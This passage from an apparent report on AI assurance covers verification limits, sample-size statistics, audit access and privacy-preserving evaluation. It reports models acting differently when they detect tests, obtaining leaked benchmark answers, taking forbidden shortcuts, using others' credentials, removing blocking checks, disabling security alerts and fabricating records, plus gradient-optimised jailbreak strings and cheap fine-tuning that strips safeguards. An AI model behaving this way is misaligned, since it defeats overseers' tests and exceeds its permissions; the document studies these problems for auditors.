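2. Some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical.
3. Those systems should meet standards that are at least as strict.
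4. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence.
5. Research could plausibly provide such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive.

The first four premises require strong evidence, but not necessarily proof. Anyone who wants to require proof must also argue that testing and other evidence can't justify enough confidence in a very capable system. Much of the technical disagreement concerns the fifth premise. The proposed guarantee has three parts, each of which faces a serious objection: a specification of acceptable outcomes, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that world model.

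Nobody knows how to write a formal specification of harm. ACAS Xu chooses among only five advisories, so engineers can express dangerous choices as inequalities. But whether a paragraph about chemistry would help a poisoner depends on what the paragraph means and who reads it. The insurer has a smaller version of this problem. If it had an exact formula for a wrongful denial, it could decide claims with that and wouldn't need the model.

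Supporters can reply that a developer can rule out some harms without specifying all of them. A proof that an agent never makes a payment above a fixed limit is useful even if the agent could do damage in other ways. But supporters who make this argument give up the general claim that the system is safe.

The world model may also be wrong, and the proof can't reveal that. In one problem set from the 2026 competition, the task is to determine whether a network keeps a small drone stable. The drone is simulated by a second neural network, trained to approximate a real drone's motion, so a proof applies only to the approximation. Engineers can allow a margin for error and monitor whether the real drone stays within it, which is reasonable for a machine whose motion they can measure. It is hard to see how anyone could do the same for the effects of a language model's answers on millions of people.

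Scale is the third difficulty. Llama 4 Maverick, which FlashProve can handle, has about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. In slides from a talk, Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing down a network can crash an interactive theorem prover, the software people use to build computer-checked proofs. In earlier slides, Daggitt (2025) says that networks have no meaningful subcomponents, so a prover can't break the problem into manageable pieces. Interpretability research might find such pieces, and Vibecheck suggests that AI can make verifiers cheaper to build, but neither has yet brought proofs close to working on the largest language models.

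### Narrow components and surrounding code

A more practical response is to prove less. Daggitt's 2025 slides divide a proof about a whole system into three parts. The first covers the network alone, the second connects the network's numbers to the quantities they represent, and the third shows that the system behaves safely in its environment. Only the first has to deal with the weights. The slides suggest interactive theorem provers for the third part but name no tool for the second.

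The competition's sentence classifiers show why that second proof matters. They are small enough to verify completely, and their designers suggest using such networks to screen inputs before they reach a larger language model. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box around the lists for known rewordings. A new rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The 662 counterexamples may not all be usable attacks, because a counterexample inside the box might not correspond to any real sentence.

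A proof can also leave out the network and cover only the code around it. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition for tools that check ordinary programs. Suppose the insurer promises that no denial of a claim above €5,000 goes out without an employee's approval. Such a tool could try to prove that the program never reaches the "send denial" step for such a claim unless it has recorded an approval. The proof would treat the model's score as an unknown number, so the model's size wouldn't matter, and replacing the model wouldn't invalidate the proof.

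## What a passed test says about behaviour in use

Proofs that cover every input exist only for small networks and narrow properties, so most claims about a model's behaviour still rest on a sample of cases. The fourth premise is that the test result holds for the inputs the model receives in use, and keeps holding over time. For the insurer, this means a score of 94% on 1,000 past claims should be a good guide to how well the model decides claims now.

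### What 1,000 fresh cases support

Suppose the insurer can no longer change its model, and an auditor then draws n claims independently and at random from the kind the model will decide. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can push the observed accuracy above the true one. For any margin δ,

P(observed accuracy − true accuracy ≥ δ) ≤ e^(−2nδ²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence:

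δ = √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 1,000 claims, δ is 0.039, so a score of 94% justifies reporting "at least 90.1%". Halving δ takes four times as many claims, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 15,000.

The 1.5-point margin given earlier for the same test was smaller because it relied on an approximation that works well when accuracy is around 94%. Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is, so it has to allow for the worst case, near 50%. An exact calculation for 940 correct decisions out of 1,000 gives a lower limit of 92.6%, so "at least 92%" is still a fair claim. Hoeffding's inequality is useful because an auditor can choose a sample size with it before seeing any results.

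The same test is much less informative for the customer whose claim was denied. Only 80 of the 1,000 decisions were denials, and 20 of those (25%) were wrong. With n = 80, the margin is 13.7 points, so the true share of wrong denials could be almost 39%. An auditor who cares about denials should draw a separate, larger sample of them.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This drops below 5% once p is above roughly 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. So after n trials with no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

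| Claim, at 95% confidence | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| True accuracy is no more than 3.9 points below the observed figure | 1,000 |
| True accuracy is no more than 2 points below it | 3,700 |
| True accuracy is no more than 1 point below it | 15,000 |
| Failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, with no failures seen | 3,000 |
| Failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, with no failures seen | 300,000 |
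| Failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, with one failure seen | 474,000 |

Few tests of language models are anywhere near large enough for the last two rows. If a hosted model fails once in 100,000 requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of finding no failures. A service that handles a million such requests a day would have about ten failures daily.

### When the provider knew the test

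Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test cases are drawn at random and that the model doesn't depend on which cases are drawn. If the insurer sees the test claims before choosing a model, it can choose one to suit them, and the inequality no longer applies to that model.

The margin of error grows when the insurer uses the test claims to choose its model. Suppose it trains 1,000 versions, scores them all on the same 1,000 claims and submits the best. Any of the versions could have been lucky, so the limit on the chance of a misleading score is 1,000 times higher, and the margin must grow from 3.9 points to 7.0 to compensate. An insurer that knows the claims and their correct answers can choose from a practically unlimited range of models, so the calculation no longer gives a useful margin.

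In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a model can have a valid certificate of more than 99% accuracy on the audit data and still score under 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. In similar experiments on fairness, the gap in outcomes between men and women was close to zero on the audit data and close to the maximum on other data. The proofs in these certificates were correct but covered only the audit data.

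An auditor could not count on noticing this either, because standard statistical tests that compared the training data with the audit data regularly found no difference. A provider that knew only a small part of the audit data could still mislead the audit. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple type of model, though preliminary results suggest that neural networks have the same weakness.

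Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three of those six are exposed if the audit uses public data, which their papers present as an option. Of the three schemes that resisted, two keep checking the model throughout its deployment. But all three certify behaviour only on particular data, such as queries customers have already sent, and don't guarantee how the model will behave for the next customer.

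### Commit first, draw the test afterwards

The remedy is to reverse the order of events so that the test cannot influence the model. Luck and colleagues do this with a protocol they call commit-sample-prove, which would work as follows for the insurer.

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor draws n claims at random and sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model's error rate on those claims is at most t + δ, where t is the error rate the insurer claims and δ is an agreed tolerance.

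A model whose true error rate is at most t fails this audit with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. The two thresholds differ because the audit checks a sample instead of every claim.

Suppose the insurer claims an error rate of 6%, δ is one percentage point and n is 40,000. The model passes if it gets at most 7% of the sample wrong, and a pass supports the claim that the true error rate is at most 8%, which is the insurer's "at least 92%". A model with a higher error rate would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing. With a sample of 10,000 and a δ of two points, a pass supports only "at least 90%" with the same confidence. These sample sizes are cautious. A calculation tailored to error rates of 6% and 8% would reduce the 40,000 to about 6,200.

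The insurer's auditor can easily get fresh data by using claims that customers file after the date of the commitment. Someone independent still has to work out the right answer to each claim.

The auditor needs a new sample for each test, including tests of a repaired model, since the insurer has to see the claims in a sample to prove anything about them. The auditor should also count the attempts, because a model that deserves to fail but has a 5% chance of passing each time has up to a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

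Fresh test data are not enough to verify some claims, such as a provider's claim that its training method protects the privacy of the people in its data. Whether this is true depends on training data the provider chose, and Luck and colleagues leave the problem open.

Public benchmarks for language models break the rule about order, because developers can read the questions before they train a model. The answers also spread. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. A model taking the test can come across them in its search results, and in some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and obtained the answers. A firm that chose its hosted model on a score like this can't attach a Hoeffding margin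 to that score.

### Different inputs and a different system

Fresh test data also mislead when they come from a different population than the cases the model handles in use. Suppose the insurer's model decides 96% of ordinary claims correctly but only 76% of claims from hard freezes, and that freeze claims make up a tenth of the test. Its overall score is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 76% = 94%. In a week when 60% of claims are freeze claims, its accuracy falls to 84%, although the model has not changed.

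The auditor can reduce this risk by reporting a score for each type of claim, which lets a reader recalculate the total for a different mix. But each type then needs a large enough sample of its own. If the test contains 30 burst-pipe claims and the model gets them all right, its error rate on burst pipes could still be nearly 10%. Recalculating also doesn't help with a type of claim that nobody thought to include.

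For language models, people often can't list the types of input. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, in Anthropic's view, results can change with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. Single questions also miss problems that build up over a conversation. A model may respond well to a user's first message and badly by the fifth, so a test made of first messages doesn't cover the longer conversations that many users have.

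The system around the model can change too, including whether the model is set to reason before answering. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved no worse than one trained entirely on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A customer who disables reasoning to save money could therefore see behaviour that a test in the default setting missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off. He studied only two small open models, and only Qwen can reason before answering.

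Adding parts to a system makes its behaviour harder to predict. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation at every stage. People are also part of the system, and DNV lists operators coming to rely on automation in unexpected ways as a hazard that can emerge after release. At the insurer, an employee who has approved 200 correct denials in a row may stop reading them carefully, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this.

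### Models that recognise a test

A language model can notice clues that it is being tested, such as made-up names, oddly convenient files or an obstacle that seems designed to tempt it. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters for assurance if the model then behaves differently. The insurer's claims model has no such awareness, but it could still react to a feature that only test files have, such as an old date.

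Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment, and asked where each came from. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Among the closed models, each developer's newest scored highest.

This shows what models can do when prompted. To find out what they do unprompted, evaluators mostly read the model's written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a developer publishes with a model), which reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are lower limits,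 because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

In its automated audits, Anthropic now also looks inside the model for awareness of being tested. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the judge found this in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The post criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

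That objection is a good one, as some simple algebra shows. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model believes it is in a test, and u the share in real use. Let a be its failure rate when it believes this and b its failure rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in the test = (s − u)(b − a)

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment on how much a model's failure rate may depend on whether it believes it is being tested. In one test environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. Suppose a model failed 7% of the time when it believed it was being tested and 34% of the time when it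 did not, and that it believed this in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones. The test would show a failure rate of 12.4%, while the rate in use would be 31.3%. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 12.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

Models can also behave worse in a test than in use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding sessions. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

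The purpose the models attributed to the test seems to have mattered most. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

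Other results are also mixed. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports an experiment in which ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when the prompt suggested that someone might monitor their answers. The average difference was about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model. But Kaplan cites research in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. These findings don't justify assuming that the effect is zero or correcting every score in the same direction.

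Evaluators can reduce s by making tests more realistic. OpenAI does this by replaying anonymised real conversations, but inconsistent replies from the simulated tools can still reveal the test, and newer models may recognise a test environment that earlier ones did not. Researchers with access to a model's internals can instead suppress the signals associated with awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's own, in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. This method estimates b more directly, but outside auditors of a closed model can rarely use it.

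Developers can also rely less on tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. The company concedes that the latest models' suspicion that they are being tested makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Kaplan notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

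### Testing on live traffic

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample from decisions the model has already made. The insurer's regulator could take 2,000 of last month's decisions and have senior adjusters decide the same claims again without seeing the model's answers. These are claims that customers filed and the whole system handled. The model decided them before anyone chose the sample, so there was no test for it to recognise. If the auditor draws at random from the complete log, Hoeffding's inequality applies to that month's decisions.

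The sample must include denials that nobody appealed, because appeals alone would miss customers who gave up. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 94% to 92%, the regulator also needs about 2,000 claims from before the change and 2,000 from after it. The result comes after the harm is done, but the insurer can still reopen the wrong denials found in the sample.

The insurer can check for some warning signs without adjusters by comparing the mix of claims, the amounts and the model's scores with those in the original test. If the share of freeze claims jumps from a tenth to more than half, the old accuracy figure is suspect. But the right answers can change without any visible change in the inputs, for example when a court rules that a standard policy covers a kind of damage the insurer used to exclude.

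Live samples from a hosted language model contain private conversations, so providers restrict who may read them. Such restrictions slowed Anthropic's diagnosis of its faults in 2025. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. Infobae reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user.

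### Drift tests and incident records

Unlike the insurer's committed weights, a hosted model can change under the same name. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A drift test checks for such changes by asking the model the same questions at different times.

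It is hard to distinguish a change in the model from noise. Suppose the rate of harmful answers on a 1,000-question test rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, or from 4 answers to 9. If the model had not changed, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time.

Kaplan borrowed his safeguards from the way laboratories check a scale. A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. Known doses are deliberate changes of known strength, used to find out how small a change the test can detect. If the test detects no change, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan also used the same AI judge before and after, so that any steady bias in its scoring would mostly cancel out.

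He also counts independent questions carefully. Two of his three test sets contain 30 questions in six wordings each, for a total of 180 prompts. If a model answered all six wordings of each question alike, treating the prompts as independent would understate the margin of error by a factor of about 2.4. Kaplan cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

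A fixed set of questions can show that a model has changed, but it can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to ask about. Incident records sometimes reveal such failures. In one internal case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. Few people would have written a test for that. Records also cover far more use than any test, so they can reveal failures that occur once in 100,000 requests. But they include only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, so a record may be empty because nobody was looking for failures.

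Incidents can also change a developer's overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from the company's earlier "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The cost of verifying continuously

Laplante and Kuhn call their approach "trust but verify continuously". The principle is hard to dispute, because every gap described here can appear after a model has passed its test. The practical question is who pays for the continuous checking. If three senior adjusters each spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 claims, the insurer's monthly check takes 1,000 hours, which is full-time work for about six people.

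Careful outside audits of language models take even more effort. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to find out how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months. Models can change in less than four months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced those models 69 days after the system card for version 5.1.

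Pre-release evaluators have even less time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard in the field.

DNV limits the work by revisiting the assurance argument whenever the system changes or a problem appears, and redoing only the affected parts. If the insurer moves its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4, it can work out the new accuracy from the scores it already has, without testing them again. But if it tries ten cut-offs on the same 1,000 claims and keeps the best, the margin widens from 3.9 points to 5.1.

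## What auditors may see and what stays secret

To check a sample of last month's claims, the insurer's regulator has to let senior adjusters read customers' files, and customers may object. The insurer treats its model's weights and training data as trade secrets. The auditor keeps its test claims secret so that the insurer can't fit its model to them.

Developers of language models and their evaluators have the same conflict. An evaluator that sends test questions through an ordinary API gives the developer readable copies of them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. They argue that contracts and no-logging policies can't rule out an accidental leak into a later training run. Some test material is also dangerous to disclose. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier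 AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that detailed transcripts could reveal information about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

### Kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could show at the insurer |
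|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Chooses inputs and sees outputs | Whether the model approves a test claim |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities | The score of 0.62 behind a denial |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Which entry in the file does most to raise the score |
| De facto white-box | Runs white-box methods on the provider's servers but can't copy the weights | The same, without a copy of the model |
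| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | That past adjusters kept denying valid burst-pipe claims |

The labels are imprecise. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box method, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. An evaluator with black-box access may get only the ordinary product, or also a version trained without refusals, the model's raw reasoning, and the option of switching off safety filters. If the ordinary product refuses a dangerous question, the evaluator doesn't know whether the model could have answered it. An audit report should therefore name the category of access and list what the auditor was able to do.

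Charnock and colleagues also grade the information and time that evaluators get. For example, a developer might give only a yes-or-no assurance about its internal test results, or share full reports and transcripts. The researchers combine model access and information into three levels, which they match to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code does not specify what each standard requires.

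Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview a company's staff and to see its governance records and how it allocates computing power. At the insurer, an interview might reveal that the employee who reviews large denials approves them in batches without opening the files.

### The case against black-box audits

The argument that Casper and colleagues make has five premises:

1. An audit should look for rare and deliberately triggered failures as well as average performance.
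2. A model accepts too many possible inputs for queries to cover, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter.
3. Methods that use the model's internals find failures that these guesses miss.
4. Knowing how the developer built the model helps an auditor choose tests and trace failures to their causes.
5. Developers can provide this access without an unacceptable risk of leaks.

They conclude that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need white-box and outside-the-box access, and that every audit should disclose the access it had.

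How much the first premise matters depends on what the auditor is checking. To check that the insurer's model decides at least 92% of claims correctly, an auditor can use a fresh random sample and doesn't need the weights. But suppose somebody trained the model to approve any claim containing a certain phrase. Testing three thousand random claims without a failure would give almost no evidence about that backdoor, because none of them would contain the phrase.

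Gradients give the clearest support for the third premise. A gradient lists how much the model's score would change for a small change in each entry of the input. A grey-box auditor who sees the scores can estimate the gradient by changing one entry at a time, which takes 31 queries for a claim with 30 entries and 150,529 for an image with 150,528. With white-box access, one forward and one backward pass through the network give the whole list. The auditor can then change the input in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeat. A black-box auditor who sees only "approve" or "deny" learns little from most small changes.

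Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Researchers have still used gradients to find strings of characters that make language models ignore their safety training. Zhou and colleagues report that strings optimised on open models worked in 86.6% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4. The method needs gradients, which supports the premise, but these results show that an auditor can sometimes get them from a different model.

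Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service removed its safeguards, at a cost of less than $0.20. An auditor limited to prompts could have mistaken the model's earlier refusals for a lack of ability.

The evidence from interpretability is weaker. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than a few even-handed answers. But a classifier can fail because it is a poor one, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

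Casper and colleagues support the fourth premise by citing audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material others had overlooked. Testing a finished model would not have reliably found this material.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. The two papers are compatible on this. The 2024 paper also says that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Its claim that their results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice is less convincing, because a model may detect the test and a provider may route test queries to a different model.

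### Security and trade secrets

Providers have good reasons to worry about the fifth premise. Even grey-box access can expose parts of a model. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers used log-probabilities to recover one layer of some OpenAI production models for less than $20. Providers later restricted the features that made this possible. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator could misuse a model that doesn't refuse requests, or carry knowledge from one developer to another.

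The technical response is de facto white-box access, in which auditors send their methods to the developer's servers and receive only the results. This needs careful design because the results can reveal the model's weights. Suppose one layer multiplies its input x by a secret matrix W, and the auditor may choose x and read the result. Setting the first entry of x to 1 and the rest to 0 returns the first column of W. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, repeating this for each entry would reveal the entire matrix in 4,096 requests. Casper and colleagues recognise this kind of danger and suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

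Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 such inspectors. Developers can require nondisclosure agreements, log what auditors open, and issue accounts that expire automatically. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk of leaking know-how than auditors do, because rival companies regularly recruit those employees. They are less sure that, without outside legal structures, developers could enforce the rules as firmly on auditors as on employees.

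These safeguards take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate cost. Providers may also refuse access because an audit might expose poor performance or careless management and lead to legal liability, and better security does not address that concern.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. The EU code calls for at least 20 business days for most models. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. During a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the tested one.

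Evaluators also had to accept some information on trust. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels. They noted that developers usually grant non-public access through individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

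Outside evaluators were still short of time in September 2026. SecureBio got four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, although SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment. A staff member at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

That month, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a different arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. This could provide much of the outside-the-box access that earlier audits lacked. But Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. According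 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, METR was in talks to take part with its own funding, and OpenAI promised evaluators similar access.

### Computing on hidden data

Cryptographic methods can run a test without revealing the secrets to anyone. In secure multi-party computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together while each keeps its input hidden from the others.

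Many MPC protocols split each number into random shares. Suppose the insurer has a secret weight of 3, the auditor has a secret claim entry of 5, and both calculate with remainders after division by 17. The insurer splits 3 into 9 and 11, which add up to 20 and leave a remainder of 3. It keeps the 9 and sends the 11 to the auditor. A single share looks like a random number. The auditor splits 5 into 14 and 8, sends the 14 to the insurer and keeps the 8. To add the two secrets, each party adds the shares it holds. The insurer's shares add up to 23, which leaves 6, and the auditor's add up to 19, which leaves 2. Adding 6 and 2 gives the answer, 8.

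Multiplication takes more work. The parties need shares of two random numbers u and v and of their product, prepared so that neither party knows u or v. To multiply a by b, they publish only d = a − u and e = b − v, and then use

ab = de + dv + eu + uv

With a = 3, b = 5, u = 8 and v = 2, they publish d = 12 (because −5 and 12 leave the same remainder when divided by 17) and e = 3. The right-hand side is 36 + 24 + 24 + 16 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 15, the product of a and b. Each party can compute its share of this total without learning a or b. But multiplications require the parties to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. Functions such as exponentials need longer protocols or approximations.

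Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way, took about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours, and an audit with 1,000 such answers would take almost two years if the model generated them one after another. Priveri, described by Scaramuzza and colleagues, takes 22.1 seconds per token on a model of the same size, which would shorten the audit to about 51 days.

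Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that only another party can read. In the Paillier scheme, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encryption of their sum. If E(x) is the encryption of x, then

E(2)³ × E(5) = E(3 × 2 + 5) = E(11)

The insurer could therefore apply weights of 3 and 1 to encrypted entries of 2 and 5, and only the auditor could read the answer. Paillier handles only sums with known weights. Fully homomorphic schemes can also multiply two encrypted numbers, but they need much more computation. Zhou and colleagues review eight protocols for private inference using MPC or homomorphic encryption, only two of which had run on models with at least 7 billion parameters.

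Hiding the data doesn't make the result correct. PUMA assumes that all parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn from what they see. A dishonest insurer could enter the weights of a different model, and the protocol would compute that model's answer. With homomorphic encryption, the insurer could multiply E(11) by E(4), and the auditor would decrypt 15 without noticing the change. To detect cheating, the auditor needs another check, such as a zero-knowledge proof about the committed weights. Priveri gathers statistical evidence by mixing in test inputs at random positions to catch departures from the committed model.

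Differential privacy protects individuals when someone publishes a result computed from their records. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε limits how much one record can affect the result, and δ allows for a small chance of exceeding that limit. A smaller ε gives more privacy. This ε is unrelated to the one in service integrity. Suppose the regulator wants to publish how many of 1,000 real claims the model decided correctly. Changing one record changes the count by at most one, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε meets the guarantee with δ = 0. At ε = 0.1, the published count is within 30 of the true one 95% of the time, so a true rate of 94% would usually be published as between 91% and 97%.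 At ε = 1, the margin shrinks to 0.3 percentage points. Repeated releases about the same people weaken the guarantee, and ten releases at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1.

Developers can also train language models this way, by limiting the influence of each training example and adding noise. Zhou and colleagues note that the formal guarantee can fail for the whole service, because components such as output filters may reveal information separately. Customers can protect their prompts by replacing sensitive words before sending them, but this hides names better than the subject of a request. In both cases, the noise protects people in the data but provides no evidence that the right data or model was used.

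| Technique | What it keeps secret | From whom | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review under a nondisclosure agreement | Weights and documents | Everyone except the auditors | An auditor leaks them |
| De facto white-box access | Weights | The auditor | The results reveal the weights, or the provider keeps the test questions |
| Trusted execution environment | Weights and test questions | The other party and the machine's operator | Someone breaks the chip's protection, or approved code leaks data |
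| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | The verifier | The provider sees the inputs, and the statement may be too narrow |
| Multi-party computation | Each party's input | The other parties | Parties share their secrets with each other or enter false inputs |
| Homomorphic encryption | The auditor's or customer's input and the result | The provider | The provider computes something else |
| Differential privacy | One person's contribution to the data | Readers of the result | Whoever adds the noise sees the data |

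### Trials that kept both sides' secrets

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes a claim in its title that seems right for secret benchmarks run on secret models. Other evaluations can manage without mutual privacy, since embedded evaluators learn a great deal about a developer by being there.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied code and biology questions. A TEE produced certificates showing that it had run only code both sides had approved. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours. The model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.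 According to Trask and colleagues, the test used five rows of that dataset.

Trask and colleagues report a trial that used real secrets from both sides. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and MLCommons, an industry body that produces benchmarks, provided prompts from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore.

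The framework works in five steps.

1. Each side can give the other a mock version of its model or benchmark, so that both can write compatible code.
2. One side starts a TEE, and each side checks the signed report of the software inside it.
3. Both sides upload their files and code in encrypted form.
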